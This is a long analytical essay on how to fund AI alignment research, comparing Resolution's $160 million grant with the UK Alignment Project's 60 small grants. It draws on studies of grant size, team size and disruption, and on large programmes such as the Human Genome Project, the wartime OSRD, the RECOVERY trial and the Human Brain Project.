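The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that funders should support a portfolio of independent research organisations instead of individual projects. An organisation that controls its own budget can change direction when an experiment fails, while a project grant ties researchers to the plan in their application. The institute concedes that many such organisations are too new to have clear results.

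### Resolution's $160 million

Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, is a large bet on complementarity. It launched in June 2026 as Sequent (Clark, *Import AI 461*, 2026). Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and from Timaeus, a research group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. They aim to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

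Resolution argues for a single organisation mainly because its lines of research depend on one another. One of them is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess answers too difficult to check directly. Game theory might show that debate is safe once the systems have settled into stable strategies, but that result would be of little use if training never led them to those strategies. Learning theory is needed to find out whether it does. The two results resemble the tool and the dataset in the two-funder example.

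Resolution argues that this exchange has to be frequent. If separate organisations shared ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have only six rounds of exchange, whereas researchers in the same building can talk every day. The argument is reasonable, but the founders support it mainly with their own experience of working together. It is also a clearer argument for a shared workplace than for a particular budget.

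Fixed costs also favour a large programme. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold their best models from outside groups without strong security, and one large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. Resolution's plan to automate much of its research also requires a lot of computing power. The founders add that one large organisation will raise money more easily than several small ones. That may be true, but it depends on donors and does not make the research more productive.

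Resolution also tries to get some of the benefits of many small grants. It describes its work as a set of bets, any of which could fail, and a handful of research directors will have substantial control over research direction and hiring in their own areas. This gives it more variety than a laboratory with one agenda. But the bets are not independent, because they all depend to some extent on theory and automation, and all the directors report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI.

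According to Resolution, $108 million of the grant is a base and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. These conditions protect Coefficient from paying for staff and computers that Resolution cannot use. They do not directly test whether the research is working, since a group could hire 80 excellent people and still pursue the wrong ideas, so they give only part of the protection that Nelson's argument calls for.

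Resolution's hiring may also hurt other organisations. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers who could help found new groups are scarce, and that recruiting them may worsen the shortage. It does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. If its researchers would otherwise have done good safety work elsewhere, the field gains less than Resolution produces. The base grant includes a small budget for regranting, some of it for alignment research outside the organisation.

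### The Alignment Project's 60 projects

UK AISI's Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards. That is an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per project.

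The grants were small, but the funders were well coordinated. They shared one application process, although UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score proposals by its own criteria. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and a research sponsor then worked with each shortlisted team for about four weeks to improve its proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors made the final assessment. Later donors could also use this process instead of setting up their own. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) allowed the Alignment Project to fund more proposals that experts had already reviewed.

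UK AISI wanted a greater variety of ideas, so it invited applications from researchers who had never worked on alignment. The winning projects come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. One team, which includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will study how rules and incentives shape the behaviour of AI systems. Another, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will test a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. A mistake that ruined one of these projects would probably not affect the other.

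OpenAI gives a similar reason for contributing. It wants outside teams to do research that would still matter if today's dominant alignment methods stopped working as AI systems improved. It thinks companies are better placed to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. This division would leave companies with the research that needs the most resources to do at all. Resolution's founders object to relying on the companies because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches.

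It is difficult to say what $160 million would have achieved as small grants. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, Resolution's grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project and would pay for about 265 projects of average size. Reviewers shortlisted only 101 proposals in the first round. The small budget may have limited the shortlist, but to support 265 projects, a funder would still have had to accept some proposals that reviewers had ranked lower, make larger grants or wait for more applications.

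The small grants were also slower to arrive. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and UK AISI promised decisions by 19 November in the application guidance. It announced the awards the following February, more than five months after the deadline, although some applicants may have heard earlier. Coefficient confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Alignment Project grantees normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, which could be difficult for a small organisation without savings.

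The Alignment Project has not yet become a staged programme. In February 2026 the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. The most promising of the 60 projects therefore had no regular way to get a larger grant from the same fund.

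Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quoted Irving as saying at the Alignment Project's launch that alignment research was not moving fast enough compared with AI development. Some of the people who ran the project later left to found Resolution. Their departure is weak evidence against small grants, because Resolution launched only four months after UK AISI announced the awards, when few of the funded projects could have produced much.

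*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a September 2026 paper and one of the first results to appear, examines a technique for shaping a model's behaviour before the final stages of its training. It acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, so it can't be credited to either alone. Resolution's grant announcement describes its plans and job openings but no research findings.

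## What do studies of grant size and team size show?

Nobody seems to have measured how grant size affects results in AI safety, but researchers have studied the question in several other sciences. Most studies find that scientists with twice the funding publish more, but less than twice as much. This favours many small grants over a few large ones, at least for the modest university grants that most of the studies cover.

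### Large and small grants

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. All of them held grants from the country's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. Fortin and Currie compared each researcher's council funding over four years with four measures of impact: papers, citations, citations to the researcher's most cited paper, and the number of papers among roughly the top 5% in the discipline. They fitted the equation

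I = a · F^b

where I is impact, F is funding, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b is 1, researchers with twice the funding have twice the impact, and the size of the grant makes no difference to results per dollar. If b is below 1, results per dollar fall as grants grow, so a funder would do better to split the money. A value above 1 would favour concentration. The exponent resembles λ in the idea-production equation, but it describes extra money for one researcher, whereas λ describes extra input for a whole field.

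Seven of the twelve main estimates of b were significantly below 1. The other five included those for total citations in all three disciplines, so the evidence against large grants is stronger for the number of papers than for their influence. Funding accounted for at most 28% of the variation in impact between researchers.

Even if a funder wants one outstanding paper, two average grants should do better than one grant twice the size. Fortin and Currie calculated that a researcher with twice the average funding should have a best paper with 58% more citations than that of one researcher with average funding, but 14% fewer, on average, than the best paper from two such researchers. The pair would also produce 20% more highly cited papers. These results are consistent with Nelson's argument for parallel projects.

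Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, fitted the same kind of equation to a much larger group, 12,720 university researchers in Québec. They compared grants from 1998 to 2012 with papers from 2000 to 2013. The table gives both studies' exponents for the number of papers, and the difference in papers they imply when one researcher has twice another's funding.

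| Group | Exponent b | Extra papers at twice the funding |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, animal biology | 0.40 | 32% |
| Canada, chemistry | 0.84 | 79% |
| Canada, ecology and evolution | 0.39 | 31% |
| Québec, health | 0.25 | 19% |
| Québec, health, without outliers | 0.40 | 32% |
| Québec, natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 25% |
| Québec, natural sciences and engineering, without outliers | 0.92 | 90% |
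| Québec, social sciences | 0.19 | 14% |
| Québec, social sciences, without outliers | 0.64 | 56% |

The outliers are researchers who had an unusually strong influence on the fitted line. In natural sciences and engineering, dropping 60 of the 3,142 researchers almost eliminated the diminishing returns. For highly cited papers in the same field, it raised the exponent to 1.22, which would favour larger grants. Because the estimate depends so heavily on 2% of the sample, it is a poor basis for deciding how large a grant should be.

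Yet critics of concentrated funding would especially want to examine outliers such as the 20 best-funded researchers in natural sciences and engineering, who received about 40 times as much funding as the rest and published about five times as much. Mongeon and colleagues found from their profiles that many were deans or heads of department. They suggest that such people may lend their reputations to applications while their colleagues do the research.

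In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) studied 182,810 Japanese life-science and medical grants that began between 1991 and 2013. To measure new ideas without relying on citations, they used the subject terms that curators attach to papers in PubMed, a medical database. Their "emerging keywords" are the 5% of terms whose use is growing fastest in a given year. Lead researchers with larger grants generally generated more of these keywords, but keywords per yen were highest for grants below 5 million yen (roughly $45,000).

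Ohniwa and colleagues' method strongly favours small grants because it divides everything a lead researcher publishes in the six years after a grant begins by the size of that one grant. If a professor would write ten papers without any grant, a 1 million yen grant that changed nothing would appear to produce ten papers per million yen. A 20 million yen grant that led the same professor to write 20 more papers would appear to produce only 1.5 per million (30 ÷ 20). The method also leaves out papers by co-investigators and staff, who tend to be more numerous on large grants.

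Their data weakly suggest that large programmes take longer to produce results. They separately counted keywords that became at least ten times more common over the following decade. In most grant programmes, researchers published the most of these keywords in the first three years. Under a programme that gave research centres more than 1 billion yen each (about $9 million), the number was higher in years four to six.

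*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject. Nineteen examined how grant size relates to scientific performance. Seventeen of these found that larger grants had no benefit or did harm, or that their benefits levelled off or diminished beyond some point. The other two found that larger grants did better, but did not test whether the benefit shrank as grants grew.

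The count of 17 to 2 makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. One of the 17 compared two groups of American heart, lung and blood research grants, with median sizes of $1.87 million and $1.03 million, and found similar citation impact per million dollars, which favours neither large nor small grants. The level at which returns diminish also varies greatly. At one NIH institute, laboratories with more than about $300,000 gained only modestly from more money, and their output fell once funding passed about $750,000. At another, returns diminished only for projects above about $4.5 million.

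Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. But the minimum useful scale may be low. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) cites earlier work suggesting that research groups need about five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence of economies of scale beyond that.

These studies use "concentration" both for a researcher receiving one large grant and for a researcher collecting many ordinary grants from funders who pay little attention to one another. *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020) suggests that poor coordination between funders helps explain why a small elite receives so much of Denmark's research money. Making grants smaller would not, on its own, prevent researchers from accumulating many of them.

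### Selection bias

Comparisons of large and small grants can suffer from selection bias. Better researchers tend to attract larger grants and would probably publish more even with the same budget, which makes money look more productive than it is. If this were the only bias, the true value of b would be lower than the estimates, and the case for small grants would be stronger.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Senior researchers with large grants may have little time for research, and projects that need expensive materials may produce fewer papers per dollar without being less valuable. Estimates of b can also be too low when the analyst cannot see all of a researcher's funding. Suppose every researcher receives $100,000 a year from other sources, and output is exactly proportional to total funding. A researcher with a $60,000 council grant then has only 23% more total funding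 than one with a $30,000 grant ($160,000 compared with $130,000). An analyst who saw only the council grants would conclude that doubling a grant raises output by 23% and estimate b at about 0.3, when the true value is 1.

As the example shows, equal amounts of other funding for everyone would be enough to lower the estimate. Fortin and Currie's claim that other funding would change their conclusions only if it went mainly to people with small council grants is therefore too strong. They checked several other public funders and found that researchers who also held grants from those funders had no greater impact, but they had no information on the remaining funders.

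They also compared each researcher's output over time, which controls for stable differences in talent. Researchers whose council funding rose between 2002–2005 and 2006–2009 did not, on average, increase their output. This is better evidence than comparing different people, although four years may be too short for a larger grant to show its effect.

Another reason for the diminishing returns in these data is what the grants covered. The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, and the Japanese grants did not cover the lead researcher's salary, so doubling a grant does not double the hours of the professor directing the work. A grant to an AI safety non-profit usually pays for senior staff too, so doubling the budget can double their time if the organisation can find the people.

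### What winning a grant changes

The best way to reduce selection bias is to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) does this for the NIH's standard research grant, using applications from 1980 to 2000.

Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren point out that one would expect a small effect in a competitive funding market, where losing applicants can find money elsewhere. The result therefore does not show that a paper costs $1.7 million. If a typical loser replaced 80% of the missing grant, for example, the grant would give winners only $340,000 more than losers.

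*The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) found a similarly small effect for New Zealand's Marsden Fund. It compared funded and unfunded researchers, using reviewers' assessments to adjust for the quality of their proposals. Funding was associated with 3–5% more papers a year, and 5–8% more when the papers were weighted by citations. This method is less convincing than comparing applicants just above and below the funding cutoff, because reviewers may not have recorded everything that distinguished the winners.

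None of this work is as strong as a randomised trial. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect of a Russian grant programme on medical researchers' output, and it reports no randomised evidence that grants make researchers more productive. Estimates from non-randomised studies vary widely.

Studies of whole fields or universities tend to find larger effects. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues, 2015) found that funding strongly increased the output of academic chemists. Azoulay and colleagues found that NIH windfalls for a research area led to more private patents. The two sets of findings are compatible because when a scientist loses one grant and wins another, the first funder's decision has changed little, but the field still needs the money that paid for the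 work.

The evidence on whole fields is therefore more useful for setting a funder's total budget than Jacob and Lefgren's result, which helps more in deciding whether a particular applicant needs the money. For years, AI safety groups outside AI companies had few other funders to turn to after a rejection, so a grant probably made more difference to them than to an established medical researcher. As more large funders arrive, rejected groups will find other money more easily, and any one funder's decision should matter less.

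### Can funders pick the best teams?

Diminishing returns do not mean that every team should receive the same amount. If the equation above holds for two teams and b is the same for both, a funder gets the most impact from a fixed budget by dividing it in the ratio

F₁ / F₂ = (a₁ / a₂)^(1 / (1 − b))

Here a₁ and a₂ are the impact each team would have with the same small budget. If a₁ is twice a₂, the first team should receive four times as much money as the second when b is 0.5, and 16 times as much when b is 0.75. Large differences in grant size can therefore make sense even when returns diminish, provided the funder knows which team is better.

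Reviewers seem to have difficulty predicting which good applications will lead to productive research. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-analysed 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20% and found that the scores were poor predictors of later productivity. In New Zealand, Gush and colleagues found no systematic evidence that reviewers' assessments predicted success among second-round proposals. Both studies covered only applications that had already done well in review, so reviewers may still be good at rejecting weak ones.

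Fortin and Currie found that researchers' impact in one four-year period best predicted their impact in the next. This helps a funder choose among established scientists, but it helps less in AI safety, where many applicants are new and the methods change quickly. A funder that cannot tell which applicants are good has a reason to fund more of them, or to fund them in stages.

### Longer and freer funding

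The terms of a grant may matter as much as its size. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of American biomedical research, gives scientists long-term support and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and predefined deliverables, and they are difficult to renew if the project fails.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, following the investigators until 2006. The study weighted the NIH group to resemble the Howard Hughes group, then compared how each group's work changed over time. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved into newer areas. Azoulay told MIT News that scientists need time to experiment and must believe that a short-term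 failure will not count against them.

The institute may have recognised promise that did not yet show in a scientist's publications, which would make its support look more effective than it was. Its investigators also gained prestige and a different source of money along with their freedom, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from tolerance of failure alone. The comparison is still a reason to distinguish large grants with strict milestones from large grants that leave researchers free to change direction.

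### Team size and the disruption index

The best-known study of team size is *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, published in *Nature* in 2019. In the preprint, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption index to measure whether later work treated each one as a new starting point or as an addition to earlier work.

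To calculate the index for a paper, an analyst looks at later papers that cite it, its references or both, and sorts them into three groups:

- N₁ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N₂ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N₃ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

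D equals 1 if every later paper in the count cites the new work but not its predecessors, as though the new work had made them unnecessary. It equals −1 if every one cites the new work together with its predecessors. With 60 papers in N₁ and 20 in each of the other groups, D is 0.4.

Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams had higher scores and tended to draw on older, less popular ideas, while large teams developed recent, popular ones. They recommended that funders support both. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) applies the finding to astronomy and describes the two as complementary, because large teams often develop topics that small teams discovered.

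However, the index depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in the example had a longer reference list but the same influence. Ten of the papers in N₁ happen to cite one of the added references, so they move to N₂. Another 100 papers cite only the added references and join N₃. The score falls from 0.4 to 0.1 ((50 − 30) ÷ 200).

In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue that growing reference lists have lowered disruption scores over time. They found a very small negative relationship between team size and disruption, which became positive for teams of eight or more authors.

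Adjusting for the length of reference lists may not settle the dispute. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains that the right adjustment depends on why the lists differ. If large teams cite more papers because they build on more existing work, the longer lists are part of how team size affects disruption, and adjusting for them would hide a real effect. But if the lists merely reflect changing citation habits, failing to adjust for them would make team size appear to have an effect it doesn't have.

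Researchers still disagree about whether small teams are more disruptive. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) maintains that larger team size reduces disruption. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that the advantage of small teams in scientific papers is largely an artefact of measurement. The 2026 paper dates from October, so other researchers have had little time to check it. The claim that small teams are more disruptive is not yet a sound basis for funding decisions.

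Even a secure finding about team size would be weak evidence about grant size, because the studies count each paper's authors, and an organisation of 80 people can publish papers with three authors each. A large organisation might also give its small teams the freedom and security they would otherwise have to seek from several funders.

### Which findings apply to AI safety?

Papers and citations are a poor measure of progress in AI safety. An evaluation that persuades a company to delay a dangerous release may attract no citations, especially if the evaluators report privately to the company. Researchers may also cite a safety technique heavily because it makes AI systems more useful, whether or not it makes them safer. Counting papers could favour groups that publish many small experiments over one that spends three years on a difficult proof.

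The finding about diminishing returns for individual researchers probably still applies to ordinary academic grants. It partly reflects the lead researcher's limited time, which constrains alignment professors as much as chemists. The average awards from the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences are also within the range that earlier studies examined. A funder with money for more such grants would probably do better to support additional professors than to double the awards of those who already have enough students and computing power, unless the remaining applicants are much weaker.

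The same evidence is of little use for judging grants above $100 million. Resolution's $160 million is more than 35 times the level at which one of the NIH studies found that returns began to diminish, and about 18 times the $9 million for a Japanese research centre. An exponent estimated from much smaller grants cannot predict what happens at that scale, and one professor's limited time is not the main constraint on an organisation of that size. Other large research programmes would be a better comparison.

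Studies of individual grants also tend to miss the value of shared infrastructure. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and comprehensive databases among the resources that have advanced science. Small grants would rarely pay for them. Mongeon and colleagues left infrastructure grants out of their data, and Fortin and Currie recorded only whether a researcher had received one.

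Including those grants would not have been enough to measure their value. An interpretability tool might cost as much as two research teams and make each of 100 other teams 5% more productive, which adds the output of five teams. A study that matched each grant with its recipients' own papers would credit those gains to the 100 teams that used the tool, and the people who built it would look unproductive. Funders who relied on such studies would spend too little on tools.

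The Howard Hughes result probably carries over to basic alignment research, where an idea may need several years and a few failures before it works. Some current funders set the opposite terms. AI Forge makes one-year awards, and the Alignment Project pays after milestone reports. Those terms are easier to justify for an evaluation with a clear deadline than for a new theory of how neural networks learn.

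Long grants have a particular drawback in AI safety, though. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso followed their scientists for more than a decade, and some funders expect transformative AI within a few years. Such a funder could still let researchers change direction without promising ten years of support. For instance, it could make a three-year grant without fixed milestones and decide on renewal early enough that researchers do not have to spend the final year looking for other jobs.

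## What did large coordinated programmes in other fields achieve?

Studies of ordinary grants cannot predict what a programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars will produce, so people who favour large investments usually argue from famous examples. These examples are more useful if a funder asks the same questions about each one. The table shows whether the goal was clear at the start, whether separate teams could divide the work, who made the decisions, what the programme cost, and what it achieved. It leaves out what would have happened without the programme, which also matters but has no short answer.

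| Programme | Goal fixed in advance? | Could teams divide the work? | Who decided? | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Yes, the sequence of human DNA | Yes, by stretch of DNA | Funders and heads of the largest laboratories | About $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | A nearly complete sequence, two years early |
| US wartime research office, 1940–45 | Yes, a military need for each project | Often, though not for radar | Scientists working with the armed services | Over $9 billion (2022 dollars) | Radar, mass-produced penicillin and much else |
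| RECOVERY drug trial, from 2020 | Yes, fewer deaths within 28 days | Yes, by hospital | The trial's researchers, with outside advice on drugs | About $2.8 million | 13 results that changed treatment |
| Human Brain Project, 2013–23 | Only in broad terms | Partly | At first, a board of three | About €607 million | Brain atlases and software, but no simulated human brain |
| Protein Data Bank (from 1971) and CASP (from 1994) | Yes, predicting a protein's shape | Yes, by protein | Many laboratories under common rules | Billions of dollars in ordinary grants | The data and the test behind AlphaFold |

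### The Human Genome Project and Celera

Human DNA contains about three billion chemical letters, and in 1990 the Human Genome Project set out to read them in order by 2005. Laboratories in several countries could split the work because reading one stretch of DNA does not depend on having read another. Anyone could check their progress by counting the letters read and the errors made.

Splitting the work meant that laboratories might duplicate one another's sequences or keep data to themselves. In 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. A laboratory that broke the new rule could expect this to count against its next grant application.

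In May 1998 a new company, Celera, led by Craig Venter, announced that it would sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project then brought its deadline forward to 2003 and promised an earlier draft. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped after its draft, while the public project continued and declared the sequence complete in April 2003, although about 8% of the genome was not sequenced until 2022.

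Many observers credited Celera with speeding up the public Human Genome Project. They may be right, but sequencing machines were also improving, and Celera used the project's data to assemble its own draft. Nobody knows how quickly either would have finished without the other.

The race gave economists a way to measure the value of open data. Between 2001 and 2003, Celera restricted the use of genes that it had sequenced but the public project had not. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would release the same sequences by 2003.

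Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that Celera's intellectual property restrictions on human genes reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. The restrictions covered 1,682 genes, about 6% of those known. By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications on its links to human traits and diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

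Those raw differences exaggerate the effect. The public project had targeted some genes of known medical importance, so Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which it was re-sequenced.

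Researchers began publishing more about each group of genes when it became public. The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as the others, but for years afterwards scientists were less likely to have linked them to a trait or disease. The data are consistent with one extra year of restriction leaving research permanently one year behind.

This is strong evidence for open data, but it does not show that science would have been better off without Celera. If the company's entry meant the whole genome was sequenced a year earlier, the benefit across all genes could outweigh the loss on 6% of them. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment might have rewarded Celera with less harm to later research. For instance, a public body could have bought the data and released them.

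### American research in the Second World War

People calling for a crash research programme often invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) argues that these advocates should look at the wider effort the project came from. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) began dozens of programmes, including the American work on atomic fission, which it handed to the Army in 1943. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes OSRD as many moonshots managed from one centre.

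The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) started in June 1940 as a committee of eight people under the engineer Vannevar Bush and grew to a staff of about 1,500. The armed services told OSRD which problems were urgent, and OSRD found universities and companies to work on them. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) reports that OSRD signed 2,254 contracts with 461 organisations. The contracts totalled more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars, or about $4 million each.

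Funding was much more concentrated than that average suggests. Gross and Sampat (2020) report in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* that ten states received 90% of the money, and that the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the centre of radar research, employed over 4,000 people at its peak. Radar work was difficult to divide among distant teams because the parts of such a complex system had to work together.

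In medicine, OSRD often funded several rival approaches to the same problem, much as Nelson later recommended to the Air Force. For example, attempts to synthesise penicillin failed despite early enthusiasm, but other researchers learned to produce it in bulk by fermentation.

OSRD had two advantages that a research funder cannot count on. Its scientists worked mainly with existing basic science, because they had no time to wait for more. They also had a customer, the military, that badly wanted their results. It tested prototypes, reported faults from the battlefield and changed its own procedures to use new equipment.

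Gross and Sampat's 2023 study compared American technology clusters, such as communications research in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, that had received different amounts of wartime OSRD support. The clusters had followed similar trends until 1940. By 1970 the most heavily supported ones were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no support. Neither direct follow-ups to OSRD inventions nor the firms and inventors who had worked for OSRD explained the growth. New firms and researchers seem to have gathered where the wartime work had been done.

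The estimate would be too high if OSRD had chosen technologies that were about to take off anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that military need drove the choices, and the similar trends before 1940 support this. But they measured the gap between places, which is a more serious limitation for a funder, because an engineer who moved from Ohio to Massachusetts would widen the gap without adding an inventor to the country. American patenting pulled ahead of British and French patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, which suggests a national gain, although Britain and France were also recovering from a far more destructive war at home.

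Patents from 1970 also don't measure how much sooner OSRD delivered radar than the Army and Navy would have alone. The speed of the wartime work suggests a large difference, but no comparison group exists.

The wartime laboratories could not share their data the way the genome laboratories later did. At the height of the war, the government kept more than half of patent applications secret in some sensitive fields, and as many as 90% in a few. Gross found in separate research that the policy hid the technology but also held back later inventions that might have built on it.

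### COVID-19 drug trials

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, doctors had no proven treatment, and researchers responded with many trials, most of them small. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) found more than 8,000 randomised trials on record by February 2022, of which only 17% had reported results.

Most early COVID-19 drug trials were too small to be useful on their own. Those examined in *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* had a median target of 100 participants, or 50 in each group if split evenly between two. Suppose 20% of patients die without a new drug, and the drug would prevent a quarter of those deaths. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, a trial would need 906 patients in each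 group to have an 80% chance of detecting that benefit.

However, collecting the minimum amount of data did not require a single large organisation. Eighteen trials of 100 patients each could together have provided almost enough data if they had tested the same drug on similar patients and recorded the same outcomes. In practice, many trials had no control group or measured different outcomes, so researchers could not simply combine the results.

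Many researchers also worked on the same questions. Glasziou and colleagues cite a count of more than 250 trials of hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug, by August 2020. These trials competed with tests of other drugs for money and patients. By that August, one large trial had already found that hydroxychloroquine did not help people in hospital.

In January 2021, Janet Woodcock, who directed the US government's work on COVID-19 treatments, said that only 5% of more than 400 trials were randomised and large enough to give a statistically reliable answer (PharmTech, 2021). That year, she and Kevin Bugin published a count of trial arms, the groups given each treatment, and found a similar share. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* used different criteria and found that 29.9% of early trials were informative. By either measure, most of the trials were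 unlikely to help a doctor choose a treatment.

Britain's RECOVERY trial, the large trial that ruled out hydroxychloroquine, was a platform trial. In a platform trial, researchers test several drugs against a shared group of patients receiving usual care, and add or drop drugs as results come in. *Choosing drugs for UK COVID-19 treatment trials* (Chinnery, Bonnet and You, 2021) explains that the British platform trials relied on independent advice about which drugs to test, with central coordination to avoid duplication.

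The organisers kept the work for each hospital to a minimum. Staff completed a one-page form when a patient joined and another after 28 days, or earlier if the patient left hospital or died. National health records supplied much of the remaining information. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) describes how this allowed as many as 185 British hospitals to take part, including ones with little spare capacity for research. Recruitment began nine days after the organisers submitted their protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*.

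The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patients on 19 March 2020. On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. In a comparison of 6,425 patients, the drug lowered the death rate by 36% among those on mechanical ventilators and by 18% among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator. Glasziou and colleagues cite an estimate that it saved 650,000 lives worldwide in the second half of 2020, with a range of 130,000 to 1.4 million.

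RECOVERY reportedly cost about $2.8 million for more than 47,000 patients, roughly $60 each. REMAP-CAP, an international platform trial in intensive care units, cost around $50 million for 9,742 patients, about $5,100 each. These figures come from the trials' own researchers and may not cover the same expenses. RECOVERY could also rely on hospital staff and patient records that the health service already paid for, so another country might not have been able to build the same trial for $2.8 million.

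Even RECOVERY could have been faster. Hospitals enrolled only about 15% of eligible patients on average, with a range of 3% to 80% across hospitals. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* (Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that enrolling half of eligible patients would have produced the dexamethasone result by 9 April and saved at least 2,620 more lives in Britain. The paper calculates that two extra research nurses at each hospital could have achieved that enrolment rate and would have been worth the cost. This assumes, optimistically, that 352 nurses were available in the first weeks of a pandemic. Still, the calculation suggests that a little extra money for the scarcest input can greatly speed up a large programme.

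### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each due to receive about €1 billion over ten years from European and national sources. Its leader, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, had said that scientists could simulate a human brain on a computer within a decade.

Neuroscientists disagreed about whether the human brain could be simulated, how much biological detail a simulation would need and what they would learn from it. The laboratories sequencing the human genome could report what share of it they had read. The Human Brain Project had no similar measure of progress, so its members could build larger simulations every year without knowing whether they were closer to understanding the brain.

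The disagreement became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped much of the research on cognition from its core plans. More than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more signed later. They criticised the project's narrow approach and its management, asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project.

Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a large German research centre, led a mediation committee that reported in March 2015 and agreed with much of the criticism. The committee objected that the people who decided how to spend the money also led groups that received it, and it thought exaggerated promises had damaged the project's credibility. It recommended restoring cognitive research, sharing control among more institutions and concentrating on data and computing tools. The project replaced its three-person executive board with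 a larger one and changed its plans accordingly.

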